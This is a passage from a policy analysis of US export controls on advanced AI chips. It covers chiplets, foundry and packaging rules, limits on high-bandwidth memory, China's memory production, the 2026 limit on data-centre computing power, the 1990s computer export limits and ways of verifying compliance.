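Companies had until 31 January 2025 to comply, and the rule does not affect dies that foundries had already delivered. Huawei's stock is the main example. If Huawei received 2 to 3 million dies from TSMC and used 1.9 million of them in its Ascend 910B and 910C processors, it has between 100,000 and 1.1 million left. The number is higher if SMIC made some of the dies in those processors. But the stock cannot grow, and its value falls as newer processors appear.

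A buyer could also order dies made on an older planar process, such as 28 nanometres, which the presumption does not cover. Nvidia's last large 28-nanometre processor, the GM200 of 2015, has 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,000 square millimetres, more than seven times its actual area. The buyer would need at least eight dies of the largest size a lithography machine can expose, and their transistors would be slower and use more electricity than the H100's.

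Dies made by SMIC are harder to control. BIS can restrict the machines and materials that SMIC buys, but it cannot expect a Chinese foundry to vet Chinese customers on its behalf. The effect of the foundry rule therefore depends on how much better the wafers it blocks are than the ones SMIC can make.

At the yields assumed earlier, a SMIC wafer provides enough good dies for about 20 Ascend 950 processors, with a combined TPP of about 160,000. A TSMC wafer of H100-class dies provides a combined TPP of about 950,000, so Huawei would need almost six SMIC wafers to replace each TSMC wafer it couldn't get. The ratio would be higher for TSMC's newest process and lower if SMIC improved its yields.

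## Can packaging, memory and design software be controlled?

Small dies become a controlled processor only when someone joins them, so controlling that step could work where a limit on each die fails. Joining them takes a packaging company, special machines, design software and, for an AI processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States restricts all four to some extent, but only the HBM restriction denies Chinese companies something they can't yet make in volume.

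### The 24 approved packaging companies

The January 2025 foundry rule listed 24 approved OSATs. They include the largest packaging specialists, ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, and small firms such as KESM in Malaysia and HT Micron in Brazil. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are also on the list because they package chips as well as make them. BIS started with companies that already packaged advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then vetted each with other US agencies.

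The only power a company gains by being on the list is that its count of the transistors in a finished package can help overcome the presumption that a foundry's die is a controlled AI chip. Unlisted companies may still package chips, and BIS states that rejecting an application creates no new licence requirement. A trusted designer can send advanced dies to an unlisted company, because the designer's own statement about the chip's performance is enough to overcome that presumption.

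The list therefore affects who can obtain dies from foundries abroad, but it has no effect when a Chinese company packages SMIC's dies in China. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country cannot join the list, because BIS expects that they could come under pressure to give foundries false information. That is a good reason not to rely on what they report, but the exclusion does little harm to a company whose customer is Huawei.

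BIS has less need for a separate control on packaging services outside China, because a finished processor above the limits already needs a licence to go to China. It has no practical way to regulate packaging services inside China, so it has to restrict what packaging companies there buy.

### Packaging in China

China is much stronger in packaging than in making advanced dies. JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics were the world's third- and fourth-largest outsourced chip packaging and testing companies by revenue in 2024, behind ASE and Amkor. SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC helped found, specialises in the denser packaging methods that AI processors need.

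Huawei's processors are the best evidence of what these companies can do. The estimates that 75 to 80 percent of Ascend 910C packages work imply that China can already join large dies and HBM in the hundreds of thousands, at a failure rate Huawei can accept. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* describes a packaging method for HBM3E, a newer generation of HBM, that JCET showed at a trade fair in 2026. The method is meant to deliver 960 gigabytes a second per stack, but a trade-fair exhibit is not evidence of volume production.

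Some Chinese analysts consider packaging the tightest constraint. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, cites a securities industry report from March 2026 which argued that packaging and testing capacity would set the upper limit on China's supply of computing power. The evidence from Huawei points more towards memory, since memory costs were the main reason Ascend prices rose. Both could limit supply for a time, but a shortage of packaging lines is easier to fix than a shortage of HBM if the packaging machines are available to buy.

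### The plants AMD sold to Tongfu

China got some of its packaging skill from an American company years before BIS tried to restrict such transfers. In April 2016 AMD sold an 85 percent stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. China's state semiconductor fund provided roughly three-quarters of the capital, according to Wilcox. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, which looked like a routine restructuring because AMD wanted to stop running factories.

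AMD also licensed its packaging technology to the two joint ventures. Tongfu's filing with the Chinese securities regulator describes the licence as free, permanent and irrevocable. It would survive if AMD sold its remaining 15 percent stake. The joint ventures can't pass the technology on or use it outside the Suzhou and Penang plants, but they may use it for any customer. In a passage about the former AMD plants, the filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer.

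That does not show that AMD's technology went into Huawei's AI processors. Wilcox found no public filing that documents the technology's use for other customers, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips. The technology is also a decade old. It covers the basic processes for mounting dies on a package, whereas AMD relies on TSMC for the much denser packaging of its own MI300X AI processor. The licence helps explain how Tongfu became good at packaging large processors in volume, but not how China learned to build Ascend chips.

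BIS cannot take the knowledge back, but it could put pressure on Tongfu, which was on no US export control list in April 2026. Adding Tongfu to the Entity List would restrict its purchases of US-controlled machines, parts and software. The listing would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025. Wilcox judges that no other supplier could take on that volume.

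Wilcox also writes that all advanced chips passing through an unlisted packaging company need a licence, but he overlooks the fact that approved designers can vouch for their chips instead. AMD is an approved designer, so it can do this for the laptop and server dies it sends to Tongfu. Wilcox suggests that BIS might refuse to approve an OSAT that holds an irrevocable licence from a US company. That would not affect Tongfu, which is already disqualified because its headquarters are in China.

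### Machines for vias, interposers and bonding

Most AI processors sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or other material whose fine wiring carries signals between dies. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a silicon interposer or through the memory dies in an HBM stack. A factory needs machines to etch the via holes, pattern the wiring and bond the dies.

The US controls concentrate on the holes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two types of etching machine to the list of equipment that needs a licence for any customer in China:

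- Entry 3B001.c.4 covers machines designed to etch vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The machine must also remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, with less than 2 percent variation.
- Entry 3B001.c.3 covers machines that remove silicon from the back of a wafer until the buried ends of the vias appear. They must be able to stop at a precise depth and to correct for uneven wafers.

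BIS chose the speed and uniformity figures because volume production depends on them. 3B001.c.4 covers only machines that meet all of its conditions, so one that etches 6 micrometres a minute falls outside it. That machine would take a little over eight minutes to etch a hole 50 micrometres deep, compared with about seven at the limit. A buyer of slower machines could make the same vias but would need more of the machines. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that BIS wanted to keep allowing sales of via-making equipment for older chips.

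Lam Research and Applied Materials are leading suppliers of these etchers. Two Chinese toolmakers, AMEC and Naura, also make them, and AMEC has sold them for more than a decade.

The December 2024 rule created no similar entry for bonding machines. Besi in the Netherlands, Hanmi in South Korea and ASMPT in Singapore make machines that bond individual dies. EV Group in Austria, SUSS MicroTec in Germany and Tokyo Electron make machines that bond whole wafers. Some die bonders fall under an older entry, 3B991, and can ordinarily be exported to China without a licence.

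BIS restricts 3B991 equipment for certain Chinese companies on the Entity List, and the December 2024 rule extended this restriction to foreign-made machines. But the extension generally exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and most other European Union members, and it does not require a licence for 3B991 equipment shipped from South Korea. It does cover a 3B991 bonder that ASMPT ships from Singapore.

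Chinese companies are developing their own bonding equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* lists Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision as designers of tools for HBM assembly. The Chinese flash memory maker YMTC is already among the leaders in at least one method, bonding whole wafers face to face. It has used this method in mass production for years, and the Korean press reported in 2025 that Samsung had agreed to license YMTC's patents.

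Interposers are even harder to restrict because their wiring is coarser than that of modern chips. TSMC has long made silicon interposers on a 65-nanometre process, a generation from the mid-2000s. SMIC has run such a process for many years, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment sells lithography machines for packaging.

BIS has a better chance of slowing the Chinese toolmakers. From April 2024, its rules on supplying these companies distinguished equipment for fabricating chips from equipment for later steps such as packaging. BIS dropped the distinction in December 2024, partly because parts shipped for a packaging machine could end up in a fabrication machine. Suppliers may now need a licence for listed parts that go into a Chinese etching machine, whichever stage the machine is for.

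### Design software for several dies

A designer who splits a processor has to decide where each die goes and check that signals will arrive intact and that the package won't overheat. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell software for this. Since December 2024, entry 3D992.b of the control list has covered design software for integrating several dies into one "multi-chip" integrated circuit, if the software has both of these functions:

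- floor planning, which means arranging the dies and their connections
- designing or simulating the dies and the package together

A note confirms that this includes chiplets. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the rule, it described more specialised software that handles complex three-dimensional floor plans and runs advanced simulations of interference and signal loss. The legal text requires neither feature, so it probably covers simpler tools than BIS had in mind.

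In May 2025 BIS went much further and told the three suppliers by letter that they needed licences to sell even general chip design software to China. It withdrew the letters in early July, during trade talks with Beijing. The withdrawal did not affect 3D992.b, which is part of the published control list, and there is no sign that BIS has removed the entry since.

Software is easy to copy, but suppliers usually sell it for a fixed term and unlock it with a key. The December 2024 rule controls a key in the same way as the software it unlocks. A supplier therefore needs an export licence to renew the key for a multi-die design tool, even if the Chinese customer bought the tool before the rule. Once the key expired, the customer would have to use an unauthorised copy, without updates or technical support, or switch to a Chinese product. Xpeedic in Shanghai has offered a design platform for chiplets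 since 2021, but it developed the platform to work with Synopsys's software, so the platform is weak evidence that Chinese companies could manage without foreign tools.

The entry also applies only to software going to Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's design office in Singapore can apparently buy the same software without a licence, unless the company is on the Entity List or another restriction applies. One such restriction applies when the seller knows the customer will use the software to design an advanced chip for production in China. It would not cover designs for chips made by TSMC, although software for joining dies would be most useful to a front company ordering small dies from TSMC.

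### How the HBM limit works

BIS controls HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

Memory sold separately needs a licence for export to China if the result is greater than 2. BIS said in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. Entry 3A090.c covers any dynamic memory above the limit, whether or not it follows the industry standard for HBM. The table gives approximate results for four kinds of memory, with GDDR7, the memory on recent gaming cards, for comparison.

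| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7, one chip | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | Not under 3A090.c |
| HBM2, one stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Needed, with a possible exception |
| HBM2E, one stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Needed |
| HBM3, one stack | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Needed |

BIS used density so that designers couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The HBM limit applies to parts of any size, unlike the density test for processors. A stack with half the area and half the bandwidth has the same density as the original, so it still needs a licence.

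The restriction also applies to Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam needs a licence too. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications from companies with a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and approve those from other companies operating in those places.

The 3.3 that CSIS gives as the threshold is the ceiling for an exception to the licence requirement. Suppliers from the United States and certain allied countries can use the exception to send memory with a density between 2 and 3.3, such as the HBM2 in the table, to a packaging plant in China. They must sell it directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship it directly to the plant. The finished chip generally has to stay below the limits of 3A090.

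If the plant does not belong to a US or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the supplier, who counts the memory stacks inside them. A difference of more than 1 percent is a warning sign, and a supplier that can't explain it must report it to BIS within 60 days. This is one of the few US rules that follow a component through the joining step, and BIS could use a similar count for small logic dies. But 1 percent of a million stacks is 10,000, enough for 1,250 processors with eight stacks each.

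The formula may leave a gap, because it divides a packaged stack's bandwidth by the area of the whole package. An HBM3 stack with a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second would drop to the limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre in a package of about 410 square millimetres, roughly 2 centimetres square. Nvidia similarly used a large die to keep the H20's performance density down, but a package costs far less than a die. A supplier who sold memory in oversized packages to a Chinese AI company would attract suspicion, but the density limit alone would not require a licence.

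### Memory inside another chip

The limit does not apply to HBM in the same package as a processor if the combined product's main function is processing. BIS applies the processor limits instead, because it considers them adequate for the finished chip. The limit still applies to HBM attached to a simple interface die that only controls the memory.

China has legally received a lot of HBM in this way. Each H20 has six stacks, so the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought contained about 9 million stacks. Those buyers had little reason to remove the memory, because the H20 was valuable intact.

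Good memory can be exported in a package with a worthless processor. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that a Taiwanese design company was having Samsung's HBM2E packaged with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, too weak to fall under the processor limits, and shipping the product to China. Buyers could then detach the memory, and SemiAnalysis believed that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy. In an ordinary AI processor, hardened resin surrounds thousands of tiny solder joints under each memory stack, so removing the stack could easily damage it.

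This reverses the chiplet problem, because HBM can fall outside its control when a company attaches it to a weak die and become useful again when the buyer separates them. BIS could address this by continuing to apply the HBM limit to any package whose processor is too weak to need the memory. A sensible test would compare memory bandwidth with TPP. But the H20 shows why this is difficult, since Nvidia deliberately combined fast memory with reduced computing power, and customers wanted the chip for running trained models.

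The removed memory added to an already large stockpile. SemiAnalysis estimated in the same report that Huawei had obtained 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

### Chinese HBM in 2026

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of dynamic memory, is the most likely domestic supplier. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and to finish developing HBM3E in 2027, three to four years behind SK Hynix. It was also opening a packaging plant in Shanghai. According to Tom's Hardware, it had sent samples to Huawei by early 2026, but Wccftech then reported that HBM3 production had slipped to the second half of the year.

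In late October, CXMT was preparing to start HBM3E production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to go ahead to China's memory shortage. A month later, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

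Huawei nevertheless ships Ascend 950 processors with what it calls its own HBM, but it has not named the manufacturer. The memory dies could come from the stockpile, a Chinese company or dismantled chips, so Huawei's brand on the memory is not evidence that China can make it.

Low yield would not necessarily keep CXMT from supplying Huawei. One version of the Ascend 950 has 128 gigabytes of memory, which would take 64 dies of 2 gigabytes each. If each die measures 110 square millimetres, a wafer has room for about 580. If a quarter of those end up in working stacks, one wafer supplies about 145 dies, enough for just over two processors.

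Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 was 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If 80 percent of the packages work, the memory for that many processors would take about 49,000 wafers a month, compared with 4,400 for SMIC's compute dies. At SK Hynix's yield, the memory would take about 17,600 wafers a month.

CXMT could manage the larger number if it carries out its plans. Wccftech's *China largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* relays a Korean report that CXMT intends to devote 20 percent of its production, or about 60,000 wafers, to HBM3. That appears to be a monthly figure, since it is 20 percent of the 300,000 wafers a month that DIGITIMES forecasts as the upper limit for 2026. CXMT would have to give up a lot of ordinary memory during a shortage and throw away most of the HBM dies it made, but a company under pressure from the Chinese government might accept that.

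US controls on equipment affect how soon the yield improves. BIS prohibits suppliers from knowingly equipping Chinese factories that make "advanced-node" memory without a licence. Until December 2024, it identified such memory mainly by the spacing of features on the die, with a limit of 18 nanometres. Manufacturers could increase capacity without crossing that limit by making the memory cells more compact or stacking the dies. BIS then replaced the spacing limit with limits on the area of a memory cell and on capacity per unit area, the latter set at 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A 16-gigabyte HBM stack that covers 110 square millimetres has about four times that density, so a factory can no longer avoid the restriction by stacking less advanced dies.

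### The hardest input to replace

HBM is the hardest of the four to replace. Three foreign companies make nearly all of it, and splitting a processor does not reduce how much HBM the finished product needs. The H100 has five working stacks, so a hidden order of 11,000 TSMC wafers, enough for about 660,000 H100s split into ten chiplets each, would still require 3.3 million stacks of the same kind. According to press reports in August 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal, which suggests that they also consider HBM important.

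Substitutes such as GDDR7, which 3A090.c does not cover, are worse. Matching the H100's bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second would take 27 of the GDDR7 chips in the table. They would spread over a large area of circuit board and use more electricity to move the same data. A processor that used GDDR7 could still be useful for running smaller models, or for the parts of the work that depend more on arithmetic than on memory.

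The case for adding packaging machines to the controls is that a few companies make the best ones, and Chinese buyers still prefer those where they can get them. Restricting the machines now might keep China from increasing its output or moving to denser connections. It would not stop production of the Ascend, because Chinese companies already have working lines for it.

The objection to controlling packaging machines is that they are older, come from more countries and have many ordinary uses. Phone camera sensors contain bonded wafers, and ordinary server processors contain chiplets. Package materials raise the same difficulty. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto supplies almost all of the insulating film in high-performance packages, but the film in an AI processor is much the same as that in a laptop processor. To restrict the machines or the film, BIS would have to either cut off much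 of China's ordinary electronics industry or trust buyers to describe their plans honestly.

Experience with fabrication equipment suggests that trusting buyers would be unwise. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and other companies used shell companies and partner firms to buy US machines under false pretences, and SemiAnalysis argued that almost any machine for advanced chips can plausibly pass as one for older chips. The purpose of a bonding machine would be even easier to disguise. HBM stacks have few uses outside AI processors and other high-performance hardware, so a large order from an unknown company is much harder to pass off as routine. That will help regulators less once CXMT can supply Huawei from inside China, which CXMT's production plans suggest could happen in 2027.

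## Can the limit be set on whole systems and data centres?

Splitting a processor does not change the total computing power of the data centre that uses it. One H100 adds about 15,800 TPP to the total, and so do ten chips that each have a tenth of its power. In November 2026 BIS set a limit on that total for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The limit closes a large gap in the controls on rented computing power. But it applies only to chips that already fall under 3A090, so it does not replace the chip-level limits, and it cannot cover data centres in China that run on Chinese processors.

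### Computers that contain controlled chips

The older control on computers has no limit on total computing power. The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips and "computer commodities that contain such ICs" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023), and those computers fall under entry 4A090. Some equipment falls under other entries because of its main function. Paragraphs ending in ".z" cover such equipment if it contains a 3A090 chip, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). For example, an encryption device containing an H100 falls under 5A002.z.

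A computer's export status therefore depends on the chips inside it. A server with one H100 needs a licence for export to China, but a data centre with thousands of weaker chips does not fall under 4A090, whatever their combined computing power.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software on a US server, as long as foreign users could not download it or obtain its code. A customer who rents a processor never receives it. Chinese companies that could not legally buy B200s could therefore rent them, and Tencent rented 15,000 in Japan.

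The new rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It adds a condition to the supply of chips rather than treating rental as an export. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

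The control applies to exports, so it apparently doesn't cover a data centre in the United States, where a Chinese company could still rent the chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, considers a policy of deliberately steering Chinese demand to the large American cloud companies. US officials could at least demand records directly from those companies.

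### How much is 12 million TPP?

TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The table extends the calculation to other processors. The figure for Rubin comes from Huawei's comparison of its own system with Nvidia's.

| Processor | Approximate TPP of each | Number that reaches 12 million | Under 3A090? |
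|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | Yes |
| B300 | 56,000 | 210 | Yes |
| Rubin | 136,000 | 90 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 5,060 | No |
| One tenth of an H100, packaged separately | 1,580 | 7,600 | No |

The 330 B200s allowed under the limit would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. Tencent's 15,000 were about 45 times the limit, and ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies use abroad is about 1,360 times the limit.

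The limit still allows useful work. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Running at 40 percent of their peak rate on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in about 13 months, or roughly half that time with 8-bit numbers. A Chinese company could therefore adapt existing models or train medium-sized ones within the limit, but training a leading model would take far too long.

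### Linked data centres

BIS counts linked data centres together to prevent operators from staying under the limit by dividing their processors among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites whose networks let them operate as one, pooling their resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. A digital connection can be enough to link them. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

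The definition works well against one operator with a private network. A customer who rents from ten unrelated operators is harder to classify. If the customer only wants to run a finished model, each site can hold its own copy and answer requests independently, so the sites need hardly any connection. The customer could balance the workload by sending users to whichever site is free, but none of the ten operators would necessarily know about the other nine.

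Training one model across several sites leaves more evidence because the sites must repeatedly exchange results. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The DeepSeek model that Huawei's engineers trained has 671 billion parameters, so the published examples are still far smaller than the largest models. But if the methods improve, a limit on each site will matter less.

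The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each customer or to all of them together. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If the limit applies to each customer, ten Chinese companies could each rent just under 12 million TPP in the same building. The word "aggregate" and the purpose of the rule favour a combined total.

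### Do weaker chips count?

The licence requirement covers chips in 3A090 other than HBM, computers in 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology. The H20 falls outside 3A090 under the published limits. An operator could therefore install 6,000 H20s in a Malaysian data centre, totalling about 14 million TPP, and rent them all to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule.

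The limit is less clear for data centres that mix covered and uncovered chips. Suppose a data centre offers Chinese customers 500 H100s, which provide 7.9 million TPP, and 2,000 H20s, which provide about 4.7 million. TechPowerUp reads "aggregate TPP" as the sum for every accelerator in the facility, which would be 12.6 million and put the data centre over the limit. If only covered chips count, the total is 7.9 million, well below the limit. BIS wants to restrict access to large amounts of computing power, so the broader count fits its purpose better.

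Under either reading, whether the limit applies still depends on how a manufacturer packages its dies. Ten small dies count as a 3A090 chip, and fall under the data-centre limit, if they share one package but not if each is packaged separately. A data centre that contains only such separately packaged dies is outside the rule. The main drawback of packaging them separately would be slower links between the dies.

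BIS could close this gap by requiring a licence for any processor that a supplier knows will push a data centre over the limit. But ordinary server processors also perform multiply-accumulate operations, so a very large web-hosting site might exceed the limit too. BIS could exempt chips below some low TPP. This would bring back a chip-level limit, but one low enough that splitting up a processor to avoid it would be less practical.

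The rule's treatment of changes in use may be its most useful part for the chiplet problem. Suppose a company in Malaysia receives small dies below the limits, joins them into H100-class processors and installs these in its own data centre. No covered chip has crossed a border, but the company apparently needs a licence if it then provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, because US rules treat a new end use within the same country as a transfer. The foreign direct product rule would normally bring the processors under US jurisdiction, though BIS would still have to find out about them.

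### Knowledge, resale and the recommender exemption

The rule depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction, but a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. BIS expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. The limit also covers indirect access, such as when a cloud reseller rents processors in Singapore and trains models on them for a Chinese company.

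Suppose a server maker sells to an operator with no Chinese customers, and the operator signs a Chinese customer a year later. The server maker did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this. The operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* exception, which exempts some foreign-made products from US rules when controlled American content makes up only a small share of their value.

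Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia processors, though an operator that only wants to earn money from the chips it already has may worry less. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", so some operators may dispute them.

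The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. BIS says it exempted them because they do not pose the same security threat. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the operator must use the capacity exclusively for such systems and report on it. A system that generates text, images, video or code does not qualify.

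The same processors can run recommendation systems or train AI models, and an operator can switch between the two by loading different software. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs processors for recommendation and has also reportedly trained its latest AI models in Southeast Asia. An inspector who counts the processors in an exempt data centre still can't tell whether they are being used for the exempt purpose.

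### When the United States limited whole computers

The United States limited exports of whole computers in the 1990s, but clusters of smaller machines undermined the limits. Officials rated each computer by its composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, civilian buyers in China could get computers rated up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers could get computers rated up to 2,000.

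A Stanford study helped the government choose those numbers. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that a useful limit had to be above the performance of computers too common to control and below the performance that important military applications required. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and expected that level to reach 7,000 by 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, objected in 1998 that the study lacked empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable.

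The separate limit for military buyers relied on sellers knowing their customers. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary in Russia pleaded guilty to supplying computers to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

Buyers could also connect machines that were each below the limit. Researchers working for NASA had built a cluster from 16 ordinary personal computers in 1994. Five computers just below 7,000 MTOPS had a combined rating of nearly 35,000, although they were much slower than a single computer of that rating on problems that required constant communication. In a second Stanford study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) proposed considering both the configuration the exporter shipped and the performance a buyer could reach by enlarging the computer without the manufacturer's help.

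The GAO was harsher in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), finding that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from clustering uncontrolled ones and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. The government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

In 2006 BIS replaced the measure with adjusted peak performance:

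APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

*R* is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. Entry 4A003 still uses this formula. It suits physical simulations, which need high-precision numbers, but it is a poor measure of AI performance. Nvidia's B300 is much slower than the H100 at 64-bit operations but several times faster at the lower-precision operations that AI models use.

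The November 2026 limit avoids the mistake the GAO identified, because it adds up the processors in a data centre and in any data centres linked to it. The parts are also scarcer than the personal computers of the 1990s, which anyone could buy. Nearly all leading AI processors depend on a few foundries and three makers of HBM, none of them Chinese. But the processors are hard to track, because there are so many of them (Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million from Nvidia for 2026) and smugglers have shown that they can move them.

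A fixed limit will also become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. It takes 760 H100s to reach 12 million TPP but only about 90 Rubins, little more than one rack. If BIS leaves the limit unchanged, the rule will eventually apply to fairly ordinary Chinese-owned business customers. If BIS raises it in step with new processors, Chinese companies will be able to train larger models within the limit.

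### What verification would need

To check compliance, BIS would have to know how many processors a data centre has, who uses them and, for the recommender exemption, what they compute. The rules already require some companies to report on themselves, but checking those reports independently is harder. For example, US-headquartered companies can receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

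Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated how close each is to practical use, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to a limit on data centres.

| Mechanism | What it measures | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Chips and hours each customer used | Deployable now | Cover one provider at a time and no privately run machines |
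| Identity checks | The customer's owners and purpose | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
| Electricity monitoring | Whether a site uses a lot of power | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot separate AI from other heavy computing |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Elaborate equipment might fake the signal |
| Inspections | The machines on site | Deployable now | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
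| Meters in chips | Amount of computation | Needs research | No working prototype |

Cloud records are the best starting point because operators already collect them for billing. They show how many processors a customer used, how the processors were connected and how much data passed between them. Combined with ownership checks, they could reveal most large rentals by companies that do not hide their Chinese parent, but not a front company that rents a few hundred processors from each of several providers.

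Monitoring electricity use is less useful at this scale. The 760 H100s at the limit draw about 530 kilowatts, not counting cooling or other equipment, and a climate model running on the same machines could draw as much. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

Location checks work by sending a chip a request that only that chip can answer and timing the response. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

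This would help against smuggling but do little about renting, since a customer in Shenzhen can remotely use a chip that is exactly where its owner says it is.

Software can also try to identify a workload from measurements such as power consumption and memory traffic. In tests that Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but the tests did not include operators who were deliberately disguising their work. The recommender exemption poses a harder problem. Companies train recommender systems too, so BIS would need to distinguish one kind of AI training from another.

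Meters built into chips could record computation directly. In one design, each security block has about 40,000 transistors and stops part of the chip from working when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these blocks would use 400 million transistors, half a percent of the H100's total. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if work started immediately, coverage would not be broad before about 2032.

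Such devices work only on chips whose designers agree to include them. Nvidia could add a meter to its next processor, but a front company ordering its own small dies would leave it out. The missing meter would raise suspicion only if an inspector saw the processor, so meters would still need to be backed by inspections. Inspections are also the most direct way to find unfamiliar processors assembled from uncontrolled dies, though they require access to the building and enough trained staff.

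Existing mechanisms can therefore support a limit on large commercial data centres whose owners want to keep buying American chips, but they are much weaker against a small operator that hides one customer.

### Systems built in China

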